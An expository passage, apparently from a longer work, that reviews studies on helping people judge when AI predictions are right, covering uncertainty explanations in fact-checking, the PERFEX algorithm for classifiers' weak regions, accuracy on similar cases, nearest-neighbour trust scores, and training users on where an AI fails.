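In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. For each question in one part of the game, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One of the two AI systems described the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. The other answered "nitrogen" with 87% confidence. The players had already answered nitrogen, which was correct, and they kept their answer. Anyone who chose the answer with the higher confidence would have picked carbon, but a reader who checked the arithmetic could find the mistake.

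Across 1,440 decisions, the teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. If they had picked a right AI answer whenever at least one of the two systems gave one, they would have reached 77.6%. The teams and the systems therefore did better together than either could have alone, which is called complementary performance. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Players rarely relied on the confidence figures to revise an answer, and when they did, they were right 52.3% of the time. Different developers had built the 16 systems, so 90% confidence from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another.

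A clear understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were good signs that an AI answer was correct, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Only citing evidence ranked high both as a sign of a correct answer and as a reason players chose an answer.

The researchers observed these decisions but did not assign explanations at random. The systems may have cited clues more often on questions that were easy for them, in which case better answers would be mistaken for an effect of the clues. The players were also experts who knew enough to recognise a relevant clue.

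### Explaining the doubt instead of the verdict

Since a written explanation tends to support the model's answer, it might be safer to have the text explain why the model is unsure. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. It computes the model's uncertainty from its output probabilities, finds passages in the evidence that agree or conflict with the claim or with each other, and has the model write an explanation based on them. Models that were simply asked to explain their uncertainty mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones. With the new method, they mentioned influential words more often, but the correlation between a word's influence and its mention was only about 0.10 at best.

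In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each, along with an AI's verdict on each claim and how certain it was. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read why the AI was uncertain, another read the reasons for its verdict, and the third got no explanation. Everyone could click to open the two documents that the AI had used.

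| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People relied on the fewest wrong verdicts when they read about the uncertainty, but the differences in reliance among the groups were not statistically significant. Each group made fewer than 300 decisions about wrong verdicts, so the margin of error on a difference between groups is about eight percentage points, and a modest benefit is still possible.

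The study's design also made these explanations unlikely to help, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right as often when its certainty was low as when it was high. Its uncertainty was therefore no guide to which verdicts were wrong, however well the explanations described it.

Some of the text was also confusing. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI labelled it false, with 31% certainty. Its explanation cited a headline denying that a professor had said this, first as contradicting the claim and then as supporting it, because the headline repeated the claim's words. The certainty figure was puzzling too, since the more likely of two verdicts must have a probability of at least 50%. The 31% came from *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the verdicts, so it was not the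 chance that the verdict was right.

Participants could check the documents whichever explanation they saw. They named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. Many more did so when they had no explanation. Those who had an explanation and didn't open both documents may have treated it as a summary, which saves time but makes them rely on the AI's account of the evidence.

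People seem much more likely to check sources that are easy to reach. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were links to other websites, and people clicked on at least one only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict, where checking took a single click. However, their participants were doing a task that was explicitly about checking facts, which may also have led them to check the documents.

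## Telling users how accurate the classifier is on similar cases

A cardiologist can't check a prediction about next week against a document, as someone checking a claim can, but she could ask how often the classifier has been right about similar patients. The classifier's overall accuracy doesn't answer that question and can even mislead her. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT's LIDS research laboratory, describes chest X-ray models that performed better overall but worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

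### How PERFEX finds weak regions

PERFEX is the algorithm that Walraven and colleagues used to find the weak region of their random forest. It needs a finished classifier and a set of *held-out* cases, which have known classes but played no part in training the classifier. It then takes these steps:

1. Pick a feature and a value, and divide the cases into those at or below the value and those above it.
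2. Calculate the classifier's accuracy in each group, and the gap between the two.
3. Try every feature and value in this way, and keep the split with the widest gap, provided that both groups contain enough cases.
4. Split each of the two groups again by the same method, and stop when the groups would become too small or the number of successive splits reaches a limit.
5. Print each final group as a rule, with its size and accuracy.

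One such rule covers 134 cases with a length above 10.77 and up to 12.39, for which the accuracy is 0.68.

Walraven and colleagues illustrate the first split with ten cases and a single feature, *z*. The classifier is right about six of the ten, so its overall accuracy is 0.6. It is right about two of the five cases with *z* below zero (0.4) and four of the other five (0.8). The split at zero therefore has an accuracy gap of 0.4.

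Without a minimum group size, the algorithm would not choose this split, because cutting off the single case at one end always gives a wider gap. The gap is 0.67 if the classifier was wrong about that case (accuracies of 0 and 6/9) and 0.44 if it was right (1 and 5/9). Requiring at least five cases in each group leaves only the split at zero.

PERFEX can also use measures other than accuracy, such as recall, the share of cases in a class that the classifier correctly identifies. An ordinary decision tree could learn to separate right predictions from wrong ones, but it could not learn recall the same way, because recall can only be calculated for a group of cases.

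A classifier can be less accurate in a region defined by a feature it ignores. In another example, 300 points have two features, *x* and *y*, and the classifier uses only *x*. The researchers switched the labels of some points with a high *y*. PERFEX reported an accuracy of 0.72 for the 100 points with *y* above 10.96 and 1.0 for the other 200. SHAP would give *y* an attribution of zero for every point, because changing *y* never changes the prediction, so a user who checked only the features with the largest attributions would miss this region.

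### How many cases a group needs

A group's accuracy is an estimate from a sample. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The interval is widest when *p* is 0.5, where its full width is 1.96/√*n*. For a width of 0.1, or five percentage points either way, a group needs

*n* = 1.96² / 0.1² ≈ 384 cases.

Eight groups of this size would take more than 3,000 patients with known outcomes, which is a lot for many hospitals, and the developers couldn't use any of them for training. In their own tests, Walraven and colleagues accepted groups of 100, for which the interval can extend almost ten percentage points either way. For the rule with 134 cases and an accuracy of 68%, the interval runs from about 60% to 76%.

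### Tests on five datasets

The researchers tested PERFEX with five kinds of classifier on five datasets. They trained each classifier on half of the data, used a quarter to find the groups, and the last quarter to check whether each group's accuracy was similar on new cases. The table gives the results for one kind, the support vector machine.

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Least accurate group | Most accurate group | Average error of the group figures on new data |
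|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of abalone (shellfish) | 53.6% | 32.1% | 84.3% | 5.7 points |
| Car ratings | 95.0% | 87.6% | 99.1% | 1.1 points |
| Choice of contraceptive | 44.3% | 33.0% | 63.3% | 7.2 points |
| Whether a room is occupied | 86.8% | 20.6% | 98.8% | 3.6 points |
| Artificial data with three classes | 80.3% | 73.4% | 100.0% | 2.0 points |

Across the 25 combinations, the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 9.3 points, for a random forest on the car ratings, to 78.2 points, for the support vector machine on room occupancy. The average error on new data ranged from 1.1 to 9.5 points. Part of this error is unavoidable because the groups are so small. If the true accuracy is near 50%, two samples of 100 cases differ by almost six points on average by chance.

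In the room occupancy data, which has only two classes, the classifier was right 20.6% of the time in the worst group. A user who reversed every prediction in that group would have been right 79.4% of the time. A score could not have shown this, because a two-class score can at most suggest that the prediction is a coin flip. The example is somewhat artificial, though, because the researchers used only two features, carbon dioxide and temperature. With all the features, the classifiers were almost perfect, which left nothing for PERFEX to find.

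### A travel model that missed public transport

Walraven and colleagues also applied PERFEX to a random forest that predicts whether people in the Netherlands travel by car, as a car passenger, by public transport, by bicycle or on foot. The data came from 40,266 trips in a national survey, and the model was right 91% of the time. A researcher studying public transport would want to know when the model fails to recognise such trips, so the team used PERFEX to look for differences in recall.

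It found a group of 4,163 trips in which the recall for public transport was 0.07, so the model missed 93% of the public transport trips. The trips in this group would take more than 30 minutes and cost more than €0.74 by public transport, but would take about 30 minutes or less by bicycle. The model apparently rarely predicted public transport when it was slow and cycling was an option.

A model can have low recall for a class and still get most predictions in the group right. Suppose that only 50 of the 4,163 trips were by public transport. The model would miss about 46 of them, which would reduce its accuracy in the group by only about one percentage point. Someone estimating demand for buses would be badly misled, but someone checking a prediction of "bicycle" would have little reason to worry. The recall would also be based on only 50 trips, so it would be much less certain than the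 size of the group suggests. Walraven and colleagues make the same point about precision, the share of predictions of a class that are right. They say the minimum size should count only the cases used in the calculation.

### Where the figures go wrong

Searching for groups with different accuracy exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time for every kind of patient, and a developer has 400 held-out cases and 20 unrelated yes-or-no features, each of which divides the cases in half. The true gap in accuracy between the two halves is zero for every feature. Any one feature would typically show a gap of about 3 points by chance, but the widest of the 20 gaps would typically be 8 or 9 points, and PERFEX would report that one. In their tests, the researchers ignored gaps below 5 points, but at least one of these 20 would almost certainly be larger than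 that. Developers can avoid this exaggeration by finding the groups with one set of cases and showing users the accuracy measured on another.

The rules also become outdated when the data change. To test this, Walraven and colleagues generated two overlapping classes and gradually shifted one of them in the data used to find the groups. The further they shifted it, the worse the groups' figures matched the classifier's real accuracy. A hospital that adopts a new blood test or starts admitting sicker patients would need to recalculate its rules. It also can't reuse another hospital's rules, since MIT LIDS reports that the best models in one setting can be the worst in another.

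Even an exact and current figure is an average over everyone in the group, including patients with high and low scores, so it is not the probability that the prediction for this patient is right. It also depends on how patients are grouped, as in the earlier example of the two blood tests. PERFEX hides this problem by putting each case in exactly one group, but doesn't solve it, because a different minimum group size could put the same patient in a group with a different accuracy. Narrower groups resemble the patient more closely but contain fewer cases, so the figure becomes noisier.

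### Five displays and one experiment

PERFEX's developers didn't test it on users. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with 272 people, who judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made ten practice decisions and then 40 for a bonus, and learned after each one whether it was right. The classifier, a random forest, was right on 32 of the 40 cases. One group had no help. The others saw the classifier's label, either alone or with one of three additions: a statement that the classifier was right 80% of the time, the classifier's score for the case, or its accuracy for similar individuals (together with the overall 80%).

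To find similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to separate the forest's right predictions from its wrong ones, and treated each of the tree's final groups as a set of similar people. The tree was only 66% accurate at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers also trained it on the forest's own training data, where the forest was more accurate (90%) than on new cases (80%). PERFEX avoids this problem by using held-out cases.

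The next table shows the share of correct decisions in each group and how often participants followed different kinds of predictions. The last three columns are estimates calculated from the published regressions for a participant of average age and practice score. "Low" and "high" mean below and above 80%, both for the score and for the accuracy for similar people.

| Shown with the case | Correct decisions | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed, figures low | Wrong predictions followed, figures high |
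|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 78.0% | | | |
| Label | 79.0% | 93% | 62% | 84% |
| Label and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Label and score | 82.5% | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| Label and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 97% | 48% | 91% |

Showing people the classifier's overall accuracy made no significant difference to their decisions, while people who saw the score or the accuracy for similar people did significantly better than people with no help. But the researchers recruited the group with no help separately, so it is more useful to compare with people who saw only the label. The share of correct decisions was 2.5 points higher among people who saw the accuracy for similar people than among those who saw only the label. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

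Compared with people who saw only the label, participants shown either figure followed wrong predictions less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high. The researchers had chosen four wrong predictions of each kind, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so neither figure significantly changed the share of all wrong predictions that people followed. Most of the improvement came from following right predictions more often.

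Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion for medicine in *Beyond Confidence Scores*. They write that information about similar past cases improved decisions and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. Like the 2025 paper, their article describes 272 participants and five conditions, and its five authors include all four from that paper. It almost certainly reports the same experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation.

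The 2025 results do not support the claim about confident errors. When the classifier made a confident error, participants who saw its accuracy for similar people followed it significantly more often than those who saw only the label (91% against 84% in the estimates above). They followed it slightly less often than participants who saw the score, but that difference was not significant.

The experiment also could not have shown the main advantage of reporting group accuracy, which is that it can be low when the score is high. The researchers selected cases so that the two figures were always on the same side of 80%, so whenever the classifier was confident and wrong, the group accuracy was misleadingly high too. A fair test would include predictions like those in the random forest's weak region, with a score of 0.8 or more and a group accuracy near 50%.

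### A warning without an answer

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, made the weak regions much weaker and warned people about them directly. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, naming what satellite pictures show, and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's label, and 25 saw the label plus a warning when the case belonged to a weak region. The researchers simulated the AI and told everyone who saw its labels that it was 90% accurate. It was actually right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one weak region and one of five in another, or 73% overall.

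On the review and bird tasks, people who saw warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the label. On the satellite picture task, where people working alone were right about 90% of the time, neither the warnings nor the label alone made a significant difference.

The benefit on hotel reviews came from those without a warning. Participants followed the AI more readily on these, apparently because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. This helped because the AI was right on 95% of them. Participants did no better on reviews from the weak regions, which carried a warning.

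However, participants could have done better by reversing the AI's answer where it was usually wrong. A review is either genuine or fake, so when a warning puts the AI's accuracy at 20%, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed it in both weak regions would have been right on 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews, or 87%. In practice, even the group with warnings was less accurate than the AI alone. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override a prediction that was probably wrong. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones may also hesitate to contradict an AI based only on a percentage.

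The bird task shows that a warning can help people who are able to find the answer themselves. The AI often confused red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. People working alone could tell them apart, but people who saw the AI's label tended to accept it and did significantly worse. Those who also saw the warning avoided this drop in performance. The warning named the two species, which gave people a specific comparison to make. On cactus wrens and house wrens, the other weak region, the warning made no significant difference.

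In most real weak regions, the classifier is wrong less often than in these. A two-class prediction that is right for 60% of similar cases is still more likely to be right than wrong, as is one with a low score. A cardiologist who sees that figure has a reason to examine the patient again or order a test, but she can't tell from it which diagnosis to prefer.

### Looking at the nearest cases

Instead of assigning a patient to a fixed group, a system can look for the past patients who most resemble this one. van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, describe a method with four steps. It keeps a memory of recent cases with known classes, selects the *k* cases closest to the new one, separates those that belong to the predicted class from the rest, and calculates

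confidence = (number in the predicted class − number in other classes) / *k*.

Suppose the classifier predicts decompensation, and eight of the ten most similar past patients did decompensate. The confidence is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. Refined versions give more similar patients more weight. The user can read the figure as "this advice would have been correct for eight of ten similar patients" and can look at the ten patients.

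This figure shows how often the class predicted for the current patient was the true class among the neighbours, whatever the classifier had predicted for them, so it is not quite the classifier's accuracy on similar cases. It is in effect a second opinion on the prediction. When most neighbours belong to a different class, the classifier may still be right, especially if it uses patterns that a simple comparison of patients misses.

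Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distances instead of counts. After removing outliers from each class, they calculate

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

If a patient lies 3 units from the nearest healthy patient and 1.5 units from the nearest one with the predicted disease, the trust score is 3 divided by 1.5, or 2. A score below 1 means the patient is closer to another class than to the predicted one. On data with a small or moderate number of features, the trust score separated right predictions from wrong ones better than the classifier's own confidence did. It was less reliable on data with very many features, such as images, where the result depended on how the researchers measured distance. Distances calculated from the later layers of a neural network generally worked better than distances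 between raw inputs, but a user can't easily see why two images are close by this measure.

The trust score also has a narrower mathematical guarantee than its name suggests. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a low score indicates that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, so it can expose an unreasonable prediction. But where two classes overlap, even the best possible classifier is often wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover those mistakes.

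Confidence estimated from similar cases isn't always better than the classifier's own score. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) compared the two on four datasets. The estimates from similar cases mostly ranked predictions better on three, including one on fraud, but worse on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. These estimates were worst when they ignored how similar the retrieved cases were. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) therefore uses similar cases to adjust the classifier's score.

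A measure based on recent cases can also adapt to changing data. In a simulation by van der Waa and colleagues, the data changed abruptly after 100 cases, and their measure recovered almost as well as a classifier that was retrained after every case. This works only if the correct answers arrive quickly, and in medicine they often don't.

The same researchers interviewed operators who keep ships in position using an autopilot and a warning system. The operators could explain the neighbour-based measure in their own words better than two alternatives, one of them softmax, but said they preferred softmax. They thought judging confidence was difficult in their work and expected a good measure to be complicated. In an online survey about a self-driving car, 40 people rated the car's past record as more important than understanding how it calculated its confidence. They preferred a general summary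 of that record to one that included a specific failure, which the researchers suspect may reflect confirmation bias. Neither study measured whether the figures improved decisions.

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) comes closer to testing behaviour. Participants predicted what a classifier would output, and some saw explanations based on similar cases. These participants were slightly less confident than the control group (4.75 against 4.89 on a scale from 1 to 7), and at any given level of confidence they were more accurate. This is encouraging, because several explanations in earlier experiments had made people more confident without making them more accurate. However, predicting a classifier's output is a different task from noticing that the output is wrong.

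The method may also suit courts, as Lau and Biedermann propose in *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors*. Courts have to reach a good decision in each case, so a system that does well on average isn't enough.

### Teaching the weak regions in advance

Users may start to ignore a warning that appears on every doubtful case. Developers can instead teach them beforehand which kinds of cases the classifier is less accurate on. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) selects examples for a training phase in which people make decisions with the classifier's help and receive feedback. It chooses the examples on the assumption that a person who has seen the classifier fail on one will distrust it on similar cases.

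About half of the trained participants correctly worked out from a handful of examples where the AI tended to fail, and they performed better. The other half did not, even though the examples had been chosen to teach this. The participants who succeeded may also be more attentive or able in general, so part of their advantage could have existed before the training.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) reduces this guesswork by having the computer find the regions and describe them in words. Users then receive rules about when to rely on the AI, and a card that summarises how well the AI and people perform.

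Language models are harder to cover with a few rules, because people ask them about almost anything. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) responds to the failure of such training for language models. It proposes judging the training by whether users can predict when the model will be wrong, rather than by whether the person and the model make more correct decisions together. With the hotel reviews, for example, a participant could know that the AI was probably wrong about a review and still give the wrong answer, so a test of accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that they had learned nothing about the AI. But predicting the model's errors better is of little use to a hospital unless clinicians can then do something about them.

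### Flagging unusual values

All these methods need past cases that resemble the new one, and sometimes there are none. A system can then warn users that the case is unusual. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) presents a related method for forecasts, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions. It explains a large error by comparing the case's feature values with values that would have led to a reasonable prediction. An analyst can see, for instance, that one input was far higher than usual.

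This explains an error only after the fact, since nobody knows how large a forecasting error is until the true figure is available. A doctor needs the warning beforehand. A simple warning would flag any value outside the range in the training data, such as the value of 5 for the earlier patient whose score was misleadingly close to 1.

A warning based on extreme values would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a 25-year-old with blood results typical of an 80-year-old. It would also flag some patients whose predictions are right, because an extreme value can make a diagnosis obvious. The warning means that the classifier was trained on few similar patients, which gives the doctor a good reason to check the prediction but is not evidence that it is wrong.
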